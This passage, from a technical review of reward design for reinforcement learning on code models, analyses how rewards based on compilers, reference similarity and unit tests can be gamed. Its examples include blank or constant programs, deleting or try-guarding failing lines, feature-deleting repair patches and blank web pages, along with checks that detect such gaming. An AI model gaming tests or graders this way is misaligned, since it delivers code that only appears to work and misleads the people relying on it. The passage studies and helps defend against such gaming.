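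An ablation on the 25-token task separates the effects of some of these parts. *Edit similarity* is higher when fewer single-character changes would turn the completion into the original, and it is 100 when the two are identical.

| Version | Compilation rate (%) | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT after supervised training | 46.84 | 64.47 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.48 | 64.71 |
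| With joint training | 64.88 | 65.46 |
| With joint training, discriminator picks the output | 81.96 | 65.24 |
| With reinforcement learning and joint training | 83.14 | 64.43 |
| Full CompCoder | 94.48 | 64.53 |

The full system's code compiles about twice as often as CodeGPT's, but only part of the gain comes from the reward. When the discriminator picks the best of five candidates, a model trained without reinforcement learning reaches a compilation rate of 81.96%, which is higher than reinforcement learning achieves alone. In the full system, this selection step adds 11 percentage points after training. Wang and colleagues did not test the system without its KL penalty or its two rules, so we cannot tell from the table which of these safeguards prevented blank code. They acknowledge that code that compiles may still be wrong and propose unit tests as the next step.

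### PPOCoder adds a reference program

PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also compares the model's program with a reference solution. For an input $x$, a generated program $\hat y$ and a reference $y$, the total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{comp}}(\hat y) + r_{\text{tree}}(\hat y, y) + r_{\text{flow}}(\hat y, y) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})}{\rho(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})}.$$

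PPOCoder's compiler signal $r_{\text{comp}}$ depends on whether a problem has unit tests. If it does, as in APPS, PPOCoder uses CodeRL's four grades. Otherwise, the signal is +1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that doesn't. The training data for completion and translation have no tests, so PPOCoder's best-known compilation results come from the two-value version.

The next term, $r_{\text{tree}}$, compares *abstract syntax trees*, which represent a program's grammatical structure. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the generated program. PPOCoder takes the matching procedure from CodeBLEU, a metric for generated code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses the same procedure and explains that the procedure first removes variable and function names because the aim is to compare structure. The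 data-flow term, $r_{\text{flow}}$, is the share of the reference's links between variables that the generated program reproduces. A link means that one variable's value comes from another. The last term is the KL penalty, which PPOCoder applies at every token.

Suppose the model must write the body of `area`, and the reference is `a = w * h` followed by `return a`. In simplified form, the reference has three links: `w` to `a`, `h` to `a`, and `a` to the returned value. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are roughly as follows.

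| Completion | Compiler | Syntax tree | Data flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `a = w * w`, then `return a` | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| `pass` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of the reference with a stray bracket | −1 | at most 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

The `w * w` version gets the area wrong for every rectangle that is not a square, yet it gets nearly the full score. A body of just `return w * h` is correct but loses points because it lacks the assignment. *CODE-DITING* (2025) criticizes reference-based metrics in general because they cannot directly assess whether code works and they penalize correct code that differs from the reference. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) still includes similarity to the reference solution among the five rewards it compares under GRPO.

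The last two rows of the table show a weakness in the guard against trivial code. Compiling is worth 2 points more than not compiling, and the two similarity terms together can add at most 2, so a do-nothing program that compiles never scores below a nearly perfect one that doesn't. The similarity terms discourage trivial code only by giving a higher reward to real code that also compiles.

On the completion task, that is probably enough. If attempts compile with probability $p$ and their two similarity scores add up to $m$ on average, they earn more reward than `pass` when $m > 2(1-p)$. Before reinforcement learning, PPOCoder's starting model compiled 52.14% of the time, so $m$ had to exceed 0.96. About 43% of its completions matched the reference exactly, which alone contributed 0.85 to $m$, so the others had to resemble it only slightly. But on an individual function that the model usually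 gets badly wrong, `pass` could still earn more.

### What flat similarity can and cannot rule out

PPOCoder started from a 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5. The results below compare both systems with their starting models on the 25-token completion task.

| Model | Compilation rate (%) | Exact match (%) | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 46.84 | 41.98 | 64.47 |
| CompCoder | 94.48 | not reported | 64.53 |
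| CodeT5 | 52.14 | 42.61 | 68.54 |
| PPOCoder | 97.68 | 42.63 | 69.22 |

The PPOCoder paper argues that the higher compilation rate cannot come from "simple, arbitrary codes that are easy to compile", because exact match and edit similarity held steady.

The edit similarity scores do rule out a large-scale switch to blank or near-blank completions. An exact match scores 100, so all other completions averaged about 45 before training and 46 after. A blank completion would score close to 0. If a tenth of all completions had changed from ordinary misses to blanks, the overall average would have fallen by about 4.5 points, unless the rest had improved enough to offset the drop, but it rose by 0.7.

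But the argument doesn't rule out a model that keeps most of the text and drops the difficult part. Suppose the original line is `return sorted(names, key=len)`, which sorts names by length. A model that stops at `return sorted(names, key=` has produced a syntax error, although its text is 86% similar to the original. If it writes `return sorted(names)` instead, the code compiles but sorts the names alphabetically, and its similarity is 69%, the same as PPOCoder's average. Nobody reported that PPOCoder did this, but the compiler signal would reward it and the similarity figures would hardly reveal it.

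Almost all the additional compiling code after training differs from what the programmer wrote. The original functions all compile, so every exact match does too. Before training, 52.1% of completions compiled and 42.6% were exact matches, so 9.5% compiled without matching the original. After training, that share was 55%, while exact matches had risen by 0.02 points, or one function out of 5,000.

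Some of this code is surely correct, since there are many ways to finish a function, and some is probably wrong in the way that `return sorted(names)` is wrong. Exact match rejects correct alternatives, while edit similarity can give wrong code a high score. The completion results show that PPOCoder learned to write valid syntax without getting better at predicting the original code. The completion task didn't include tests, so its results don't show whether PPOCoder got better at writing working code.

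### Translation, with and without tests

PPOCoder's designers also trained it to translate programs among six languages, using the compiler signal and the similarity terms. They make the same argument here with CodeBLEU scores, which mostly held steady or rose as compilation rates climbed. This evidence is weaker because CodeBLEU combines text overlap with the same two structural matches that PPOCoder's reward includes, so the model was trained on part of the metric.

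The cases where CodeBLEU fell are more telling. In one direction between Python and C, the compilation rate rose from 70.81% to 95.80% while CodeBLEU dropped from 56.83 to 52.15. In one direction between Java and C, compilation rose from 67.89% to 82.16% while CodeBLEU dropped from 64.71 to 60.52. (The paper labels the directions inconsistently.) A model that simplifies code to make it compile would be expected to produce this pattern. But the test sets for these pairs contain only 24 and 28 programs, so the increase for Python and C is six more programs that compile.

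A second translation benchmark, TransCoder, does include unit tests. PPOCoder's designers used it only for evaluation, after removing functions that also appeared in the training data. The averages over six translation directions among C++, Java and Python are:

| Outcome (%) | CodeT5 | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.9 | 56.3 |
| Compile error | 43.2 | 13.3 |
| Runtime error | 11.1 | 11.5 |
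| Failed a test | 9.95 | 13.4 |
| Timeout | 4.05 | 5.6 |

Compile errors fell by 30 points and correct translations rose by 24, so most of the gain in compilation was also a gain in correctness. (The CodeT5 figures for Java to Python add up to 110%, but the averages are consistent with a misprint in that column.) For Python to C++, compile errors fell by 26 points, but correct translations rose by only 13 and failed tests rose by 12.

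This is good evidence against widespread gaming in translation, but it may not carry over to completion. A translation model has the full source program, which determines what the output should do. A model that completes a function often has to guess what the author intended, and successful compilation doesn't show whether it guessed correctly.

### Which part of the reward did the work

The PPOCoder paper tests the reward with and without each of its parts on translation between Java and Python. Before this training, about 61% of CodeT5's translations compiled. Training with both similarity terms raised the rate to 87.9%, and adding the compiler signal raised it to 92.1%. The compiler signal without the similarity terms brought only a minor improvement, which the paper attributes to sparse feedback, since the model receives the signal only once, at the end of each program.

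Most of the improvement in compilation therefore came from rewarding similarity to programs that compile. PPOCoder is weaker evidence for compiler rewards than it appears from its headline numbers, because a model could learn much of the same thing from supervised training on the same references.

A further ablation measured both compilation and correctness. Here the designers trained on APPS and tested on the short Python problems of MBPP.

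| Reward | Compilation rate (%) | Solved at first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (CodeT5) | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Four grades | 71.2 | 16.4 |
| Four grades and data flow | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| Four grades and syntax tree | 90.2 | 18.3 |
| All terms | 96.5 | 26.1 |

The designers point out that the compilation rate and the share of problems solved generally rise together, but the middle rows of the table fit this pattern poorly. The syntax-tree term raised the compilation rate by 19 points and the share of problems solved by only 1.9. The data-flow term raised them by 4 points and almost 5, so the compilation rate is a poor guide to which of these two versions solves more problems.

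The designers credit the KL penalty with keeping the model away from short, easy code. Their ablation shows that the penalty raises the compilation rate on the Java and Python task, but trivial code would also compile at a high rate. To test the claim, they would have needed to compare the length or correctness of programs generated with and without the penalty. Korbak and colleagues caught the shift to one-line functions by tracking length and complexity during training.

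### RLCF pairs the compiler with a discriminator

Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, replaced PPOCoder's fixed similarity formulas with a learned judge. Their method, RLCF, trains models to complete Java programs without using tests. If a completion fails to compile, it scores −1, and training cuts it off at the first error so that the penalty lands near the fault. If it compiles, a discriminator compares it with a human-written solution without being told which is which. The score is

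$$D = \tanh\big(f(x, \hat y) - f(x, y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's estimate of how likely a program is to be a human solution to the problem $x$. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the model's program looks more human than the real one. Unlike CompCoder's discriminator, this one judges whether the code suits the problem.

Under this reward, compiling alone earns almost nothing. An empty program that the discriminator classifies as machine-written scores close to −1, about the same as a program with a syntax error. In PPOCoder, the same empty program would gain 2 points just by compiling.

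Jain and colleagues argue that neither the compiler nor the discriminator is enough on its own, and they give an example of each failure from training. The task was to print "bust" if three numbers add up to at least 22 and "win" otherwise. The model wrote code that passed every check but made no sense when trained with only the compiler, and code that closely resembled the human solution but contained trivial errors when trained with only the discriminator.

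They also measured the first failure by training a version of CodeRL whose reward depended only on whether the code compiled. The table gives first-attempt results on short Java problems for CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter model. Every version received the same fine-tuning on similar problems before the test.

| Additional training | Compiles (%) | Runs without crashing (%) | Passes all tests (%) |
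|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.68 | 54.63 | 4.54 |
| Supervised training on Java | 66.18 | 56.55 | 5.20 |
| CodeRL with a compile-only reward | 72.39 | 62.33 | 3.62 |
| RLCF | 71.82 | 63.58 | 5.08 |

The compile-only reward produced the most compiling code and the fewest correct programs, although the drop in correct programs is small and the test set has only about 190 problems. With CodeT5, the same reward raised the compilation rate by 5 points and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 4.15% compared with 4.17%. These results show at least that a model can learn to write code that compiles more often without writing more correct programs.

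RLCF avoided the drop, but with CodeGen it did no better on the first attempt than plain supervised training. Its advantage was clearer with CodeT5, where it reached 6.32%, compared with 4.68% for supervised training.

The problem persisted in a recent experiment with a larger model and a newer training method. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to build small web apps. When the reward came only from a compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code, about 74% of the apps compiled. But the model had learned to write a minimal page skeleton followed by repeated or placeholder text, and the apps displayed a blank page. When Yang and colleagues added a language model that read the code and scored how well it did the task, quality began to improve along with compilation. They ran each configuration only once, but the blank pages are direct evidence that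 the model gamed the reward.

A model can learn to exploit a judge of this kind. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on a language-model judge's scores showed severe reward hacking when evaluated by a stronger judge. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference. RLCF limits this problem by running the compiler first. A program that does not compile scores −1 regardless of the discriminator's output, so the model can exploit the discriminator's mistakes only with code that compiles.

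## RLTF: penalties for the line that failed

RLCF cut a program off at its first compile error so that the penalty would fall near the fault. In 2023, researchers at Tencent extended this idea with RLTF (Reinforcement Learning from Unit Test Feedback), which uses the type of an error to determine which part of the program to penalize. Its models are outdated. The main one had 770 million parameters and solved 1.45% of the APPS test problems on the first attempt. But the design is still the closest precedent in code generation for rewards that use an error's type and location, as some rewards for theorem provers now do.

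### Training on fresh programs

According to *RLTF*, CodeRL and PPOCoder both trained on programs collected in advance. RLTF instead runs two copies of the model with the same weights. One copy writes programs and runs them against the tests, and the other trains on the results. New results replace old ones in a buffer, so the model always trains on programs it wrote recently. Three machines generated and tested programs for every one that trained.

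This online sampling creates the feedback loop that CodeRL lacked, so RLTF optimizes more strongly for CodeRL's four grades than CodeRL did. It has no KL penalty either, but it keeps the supervised loss on human solutions.

Running so many untested programs also exposed a weakness in the APPS test software. Some programs froze the whole generating process by causing a segmentation fault, a memory error that Python's `try` statement cannot catch. The Tencent researchers fixed this by running the tests in separate processes.

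### Three signals

The training loss has four parts, which the researchers simply add together:

$$L = L_{\text{supervised}} + L_{\text{coarse}} + L_{\text{fine}} + L_{\text{adaptive}}.$$

The coarse signal gives the whole program its CodeRL grade, from −1.0 for a syntax error to +1.0 for passing every test. The adaptive signal also covers the whole program, but it gives credit for each test passed:

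$$R_{\text{adaptive}} = 1.3\,s - 0.3,$$

where $s$ is the share of the tests that the program passes. The formula gives −0.3 to a program that passes no tests and +1.0 to one that passes them all, the same values as CodeRL's top two grades. Programs that pass only some tests score in between. For both signals, training subtracts the score of a baseline program, the best one the model has written so far for the same problem.

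The fine signal applies only to programs that raise an error. It is a penalty of −0.3 with no baseline, and the type of error determines where it falls:

| Part of the program penalized | Errors |
|---|---|
| The line that Python reports | Most syntax errors, index out of range, wrong type, unsuitable value, no input left to read, undefined name, missing dictionary key, failed import, division by zero, any error not listed here |
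| The whole program | Timeout, recursion that goes too deep, syntax error in a program cut off at the length limit |
| None | Wrong indentation, unclosed triple quotes |

The rationale for penalizing a single line is that an undefined name usually has a local cause, so repairing that line stops the error. A timeout usually comes from the choice of algorithm, which no single line contains. RLTF exempts indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes because they have too many possible causes to locate. An unclosed triple quote, for example, turns the rest of the program into text, so Python doesn't detect the error until the end of the file.

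A model could gain little from this exemption. The coarse signal still applies, and an indentation error presumably scores −1.0 because Python classes it as a syntax error. A crash scores −0.9 in total, with −0.6 from the coarse signal and −0.3 from the fine one. Bad indentation therefore still scores worse than a crash, but only by 0.1, compared with 0.4 in CodeRL.

### What a line penalty can teach

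One line is much shorter than a program, so a penalty on that line alone would have little weight. RLTF compensates by multiplying the fine penalty by

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{tokens in the program}}{\text{tokens in the penalized part}}.$$

For a 10-token line in a 200-token program, $\alpha$ is 20, so each token on the line gets a weight of −0.3 × 20 = −6. A penalty on the whole program would give each of the 200 tokens a weight of −0.3. Both penalties total −60, but the line penalty applies all of it to a twentieth of the tokens. By the published formulas, each token on the failed line is weighted six times as heavily as a token of a human solution in the supervised loss, and in the opposite direction.

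Suppose the task is to read two numbers and print their difference:

```python
a, b = input().split()
print(a - b)
```

Python reads input as text and cannot subtract one piece of text from another, so it reports a type error on the second line. The fine penalty then makes `print(a - b)` less likely at that point. The penalty doesn't specify what should replace the line, so the lost probability goes mainly to alternatives that were already likely.

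The reported line may not be the one that needs to change. The neatest fix converts the input to numbers on the first line, with `a, b = map(int, input().split())`, and leaves the second line, `print(a - b)`, unchanged. The penalty makes the second line less likely after the faulty first line. But the same weights produce both versions of the program, so the penalty may also make the second line less likely after the corrected first line.

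The table compares the original program with three ways of removing the error. It assumes that the correct answer is 0 in 2 of the 20 tests and that a crash counts as a failed test in the adaptive formula. The baseline has not been subtracted from the scores.

| Version | Coarse | Fine | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which crashes | −0.6 | −0.3 on line 2 | −0.3 |
| Converts the input to numbers | +1.0 | none | +1.0 |
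| Deletes line 2 and prints nothing | −0.3 | none | −0.3 |
| Catches the error and prints 0 | −0.3 | none | −0.17 |

The fine signal's penalty disappears whether the model corrects the line, deletes it or guards it. The other two signals can reward a correction more than a deletion or a guard, but only if the model writes a correction. On a problem that the model never solves, deleting or guarding the line may earn the highest reward of anything it tries.

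RLTF pays twice as much as CodeRL for hiding a crash, if we count the fine penalty as though it covered the whole program. Replacing a crash with silence gains 0.3 from the coarse signal and 0.3 from the fine one. But the gain from replacing silence with a correct program also doubles, from 1.3 to 2.6. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. It earns more on average than an empty program when

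$$2p - 1.2\,(1-p) > -0.6,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 18.75%, exactly the threshold for CodeRL. The fine penalty made hiding errors more attractive in absolute terms, but the adaptive signal made success more attractive by the same factor.

StepCoder, by Dou and colleagues, updates the model only on tokens from code that the tests ran, and it treats all of that code alike. The rest of the program, such as the body of an `if` whose condition is never true, cannot have affected the result. In an ablation on APPS+, this masking raised the pass rate of ordinary PPO from 31.7% to 34.6%. RLTF, which has the more ambitious aim of finding the line at fault, reached 32.7% with the same starting model and data.

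### Credit for passing some of the tests

The adaptive signal has the same weakness as FALCON's similar term: a program that always prints "NO" gets +0.35 if that answer is correct in 10 of 20 tests. Its coarse score is −0.3, so the two add up to +0.05. Whether training reinforces the program depends on the best earlier program for that problem:

| Best earlier program | Coarse difference | Adaptive difference | Total |
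|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on every test | +0.3 | +0.65 | +0.95 |
| Runs and passes 4 of 20 tests | 0 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Runs and passes 10 of 20 tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes every test | −1.3 | −0.65 | −1.95 |

On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, the first program to print a constant "NO" is likely to set a record and be strongly reinforced. Later copies only equal the record, so they get nothing. This limits the feedback loop, but it also penalizes real attempts to solve the problem. A program that passes 6 of the 20 tests now gets −0.26, even if one small fix would make it correct.

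The constant answer is also harder to beat than an empty program. If real attempts either passed every test or crashed, they would have to pass more than 39% of the time to earn a higher average reward than the constant answer. RLTF's main model passed about 4% of introductory problems and 1% of interview problems. Real attempts that fail often still pass some tests, which narrows the gap.

Partial credit has an advantage when the tests are faulty. If one of 20 tests has the wrong expected output, a correct program gets only −0.3 from CodeRL's grades but +0.935 from the adaptive formula. Agentica and Together AI, who trained the coding model DeepCoder, tried APPS and several other datasets and found that some had flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards and destabilized training. They kept only problems whose official solutions pass every test.

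DeepCoder's reward depends on the final outcome. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes this as a way to stop the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling only the easy cases. Other systems still give partial credit. The system in *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write faster code, first builds a denser signal from execution outcomes and only then rewards speed.

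The best evidence on partial credit comes from a controlled comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of four to seven billion parameters with either a binary reward or the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. They made four comparisons, one for each model using GRPO and one for a single model using a second algorithm without GRPO's rescaling. In the main experiment, partial credit led early in training, but the lead disappeared. By the end, the share of problems solved on the first attempt differed by 0.3 points or less in three comparisons, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the other. With 16 attempts per problem, the binary reward was ahead in all four by about 2 points.

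To find out why, they took 392 problems for which a partly trained model had written 16 programs each, none fully correct. They applied a single update based on partial credit and checked whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average its likelihood hardly changed, because some programs in a group pushed the model towards the solution and others pushed it away.

Li and colleagues then had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the failed programs into those close to a correct solution and those with an unproductive approach. In 116 of the 318 problems that had both kinds, an unproductive program passed more tests than any near-correct one. For example, one brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, while a program with a better method but a logical error scored lower. With other prompts and a second judge model, this happened in 29% to 37% of the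 problems that had both kinds.

Most of the unproductive programs, such as slow brute-force solutions, were real attempts at the task rather than gaming, though some were fitted to the tests. The result shows a more basic weakness of partial credit, since passing more tests does not reliably mean that a program is closer to correct. RLTF differs in its baseline and extra signals, so the result may not transfer exactly, but RLTF's own ablation also found only a small benefit from the adaptive signal.

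### How much the gains can support

The Tencent researchers added the signals one at a time to CodeT5, the model CodeRL also used. The table gives the percentage of APPS test problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 4.68 | 10.51 | 17.80 |
| With coarse signal | 1.37 | 3.50 | 4.92 | 10.63 | 18.31 |
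| With coarse and fine | 1.41 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 11.08 | 19.32 |
| With all three | 1.45 | 3.78 | 5.21 | 11.23 | 19.92 |

The total gain on the first attempt is 0.15 percentage points, or seven to eight more problems out of 5,000. The coarse signal added more than the fine signal for 1 and 10 attempts. The fine signal, which the researchers credit with the largest improvement, added the most only for 5, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

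The figures in every column rise from top to bottom, which suggests that the gains are more than noise. But each row describes a single trained model, so the columns are not independent evidence. The researchers give one figure per setting and do not report how much it varies between training runs, so a difference of 0.04 points between two rows cannot show that a signal helped.

Other choices mattered as much as the reward. With the coarse signal alone, switching from fixed to fresh programs raised the first-attempt score from 1.29% to 1.37%. Adding the fine and adaptive signals raised it by another 0.08 points, to 1.45%. Lowering the temperature, which makes the sampled programs less varied, reduced the full system's score to 1.34%, below the 1.37% achieved with the coarse signal alone.

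The researchers also varied the size of the fine penalty:

| Fine penalty | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 1 attempt (%) | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Solved in 5 attempts (%) | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.67 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| Solved in 10 attempts (%) | 4.72 | 4.99 | 5.10 | 5.04 | 5.06 | 5.00 |

Any penalty did better than none, but its size made little difference. The score without a penalty is close to the supervised-only score in the previous table, so the researchers probably ran this test without the other two signals. If so, the line penalty alone did about as well as the coarse and fine signals together (1.40% against 1.41%). That would mean that penalizing errors, with no reward for success, still made correct programs slightly more common.

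The gain at 1,000 attempts is the most informative, at 2.12 points, or 106 more problems solved at least once. If the model had largely switched to empty or constant programs on hard problems, its attempts would have become more alike and it would probably have lost some of its rare successes. The gain doesn't rule out such programs on problems the model could never solve.

RLTF improved a larger model more. It raised the pass rate of CodeGen, which has 2.7 billion parameters, from 1.64% to 2.04% on the first attempt and from 21.44% to 23.96% with 1,000 attempts. The researchers conclude that RLTF helps larger models more, but they compared only two models, which also differ in architecture and earlier training.

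The same paper casts doubt on CodeRL's gains. When the Tencent researchers reran CodeRL without critic sampling, it solved 1.30% of problems on the first attempt, compared with the 2.20% that Le and colleagues had measured. The supervised-only model in the ablation also scored 1.30%, so on this measurement CodeRL's grades and critic together added nothing. The model trained on fixed programs with only the coarse signal scored about the same, at 1.29%.

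The rerun is not conclusive. Le and colleagues measured 2.00% for their own supervised model, so the two groups' sampling or testing must have differed in ways that affected every score. CodeRL's 17.78% for 1,000 attempts is also identical to the figure Le and colleagues published, so the Tencent researchers may have copied that column. With critic sampling, they list CodeRL at 2.57% for one attempt and 6.21% for five, slightly below the 2.69% and 6.81% that Le and colleagues reported. RLTF with critic sampling reached 3.27% and 7.80%. Critic sampling more than doubled RLTF's first-attempt score, so it mattered far more than any of the three signals.

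Dou and colleagues' comparison on a stronger model is a better test because they ran all the methods themselves. On APPS+, RLTF scored 32.7%, PPOCoder scored 32.1%, and ordinary PPO, which uses only the four grades, scored 31.7%. On two other benchmarks, RLTF scored 0.2 points above ordinary PPO and 1.2 points below it. APPS+ has only about three tests per problem, compared with 21 in APPS, so the adaptive signal had fewer steps. Together, these results suggest that using an error's type and location helps slightly, but they are too weak to show which part of the design is responsible.

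### Fewer errors, more wrong answers

The Tencent researchers also sorted CodeGen's programs by outcome before and after training, with an average of 20 programs for each of the 5,000 test problems. After RLTF, fewer programs raised an error and more passed, especially on introductory problems. Most types of error became less common, with syntax errors falling the most. The share of correct programs rose by only about 0.4 points, so if errors fell by more than that, the share of programs that ran but failed tests must have risen.

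RLTF's training shifted failures from errors to failed tests, whereas CodeRL's led to more crashes and fewer failed tests. We would expect RLTF's shift if the model had learned to guard or delete failing lines, but also if it had learned to write valid code without learning to solve harder problems.

Timeouts increased slightly. The researchers attribute this to programs that used to stop at other errors, mostly syntax errors, and now run long enough to time out. That explanation is plausible, and the reward doesn't favor a timeout over a wrong answer. A timeout gets the same grade as a crash and a fine-grained penalty on the whole program, so a model gaming the reward would do better to print something and stop. Gaming could still cause timeouts by accident, because a loop that keeps retrying a failing line inside a `try` statement hides the error and never ends.

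The researchers do not report any guarded, empty or constant programs. The only gaming they mention is that the visible tests in MBPP may occasionally encourage a model to hard-code answers, which Le and colleagues had also noted. They acknowledge that the hidden tests may not be varied enough, so a program that passes them may still be wrong.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained open models with many variants of reinforcement learning and found that the models learned to exploit the grader very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. RLTF's small models are therefore unlikely to have gamed their grader in sophisticated ways. The finding is weaker evidence against constant answers, which require no discovery. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw Qwen3 4B learn to print them without being prompted to look for exploits.

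Four kinds of data would help separate the benign explanation from gaming:

- The outcome chart could show syntax errors and crashes separately. If nearly all the new failed tests came from programs that previously did not parse, hidden crashes would be a minor factor.
- The researchers could strip the `try` statements from failed programs and run them again. A crash that reappears was hidden, not repaired.
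- They could run each failed program on varied inputs to see whether its output changes, and compare its share of passed tests with what the best constant answer would get on the same problem.
- They could repeat these counts throughout training, with and without the fine penalty. Gaming should grow as training continues and should be more common with the penalty.

Later work on reward hacking uses similar checks. Researchers at EleutherAI tracked the gap between scores from an exploitable grader and a secure one. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that gives coding models many opportunities to cheat. It checks for cheating with tests that the model never sees, language-model judges, a detector for edited test files and human review. These methods revealed models that had hard-coded the answers to test cases.

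The outcome counts alone cannot show whether RLTF's trained model writes programs that hide crashes or return constant answers, but another group could still check by generating programs and reading them. The *RLTF* code page links to the trained CodeT5 model and includes scripts for generating programs and running the tests.

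## Program repair agents rewarded for removing errors

CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF train models to write new programs, whereas a repair system starts with a faulty program and changes it until the fault is gone. This allows another shortcut, which is to delete the code that causes the error. CompCoder's blank programs are an extreme version of this, but a repair system can delete a single line and leave the program looking almost unchanged.

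### GenProg and the patches that deleted features

The shortcut predates language models. GenProg, an automatic repair system from around 2010, makes random changes to C programs and uses the number of tests passed to decide which variants to develop further. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real open-source software.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked GenProg's 414 published patches. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every test input. Only 110 patches were plausible, and 5 were correct. Those 5 repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

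GenProg had accepted the other 304 patches because of faults in the test software. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal of success, and ignored its output. For the language PHP, GenProg ran the test script with the same PHP interpreter it had just patched. A patch could therefore affect its own grade, and an interpreter crash could count as a pass. Of 196 PHP patches, 29 were plausible.

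Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. In a common case, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made every test pass. Some libtiff patches removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

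Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone could go. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Kali's 3 correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair, so a rule against all deletion would reject some correct patches.

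Better tests stopped the deletions but did not lead to real repairs. When Qi and colleagues fixed the test software, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. They suggest that GenProg's possible changes may not have included a correct repair, or that its search had too little to guide it. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than no patch. Error-graded rewards are meant to distinguish between the two.

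GenProg searches for each patch separately and does not train a model, so it could not learn a tendency to delete code. Its results show only that deletions are easy to find and pass weak tests. A policy trained on the same tests would also be rewarded for these deletions.

### DeepFix checks which words survive

Compile errors are even easier to remove than failed tests, because a compiler doesn't check whether a program still works as intended. *DeepFix* (Gupta, Pal and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem before anyone had applied reinforcement learning to it, using a neural network that repairs C programs written by students in an introductory course. The researchers trained the network with supervised learning on correct programs in which they had planted errors.

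DeepFix proposes a replacement for one line at a time, and a separate program decides whether to accept it. That program rejects any replacement that makes the compiler report more errors than before. Deleting the faulty line would often pass this test, so Gupta and colleagues also required the new line to keep the identifiers and keywords of the old one. If a student writes `total = total + x` without a semicolon, DeepFix can add the semicolon but cannot remove the statement.

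DeepFix made 1,881 of 6,971 student programs compile (27%) and removed some errors from another 1,338. It had no reward to maximize, so these results cannot show whether the second condition would stop a model trained to get around it.

### RLAssist: an agent that can edit only punctuation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction* (Gupta, Kanade and Shevade, 2018) introduced RLAssist, which uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to make the same kind of repair. The agent sees the program text and the position of a cursor, but not the compiler's messages. The cursor starts at the first token. At each step the agent moves it one token to the right, moves it to the start of the next line, or makes an edit. An episode ends when the program compiles, when the agent moves past the last token, or after 100 steps.

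The reward has four parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any step | −0.005 |
| An edit, in addition to the step | −0.025 |
| An edit that fixes at least one error | +0.045 |
| The program compiles | +1 |

An edit that fixes an error therefore yields a net reward of 0.015, equal to the penalty for three cursor moves. An agent that removes some errors but never gets the program to compile will usually end with a negative total, so it has little incentive to settle for a partial repair.

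RLAssist limits the agent's edits so that it cannot remove statements or turn them into comments, however much that would increase its reward. The agent can insert or delete only semicolons, parentheses, braces, periods and commas, and it can make four fixed replacements, such as changing a comma to a semicolon. It cannot change names, numbers, operators or keywords.

RLAssist also rejects any edit that increases the number of errors. Gupta and colleagues introduced this rule to make the search easier and to prevent arbitrary changes, but it also stops the agent from inserting a stray comma and deleting it again to collect the reward for fixing an error. With the rewards in the table, the agent would have no reason to do this even without the rule, because each round would lose 0.015. But Gupta and colleagues also trained a version with no penalty for edits, in which only the rule prevented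 it. Each round would have earned 0.035, and the fifty rounds that fit into an episode would have earned 1.75, more than the reward for a program that compiles.

RLAssist needed a version without the edit penalty because an agent trained with the penalty and no examples avoided making edits and made no progress in 1.5 million episodes. Removing the penalty solved this, as did showing the agent correct sequences of edits for a tenth of the training programs, which is what the main version of RLAssist does.

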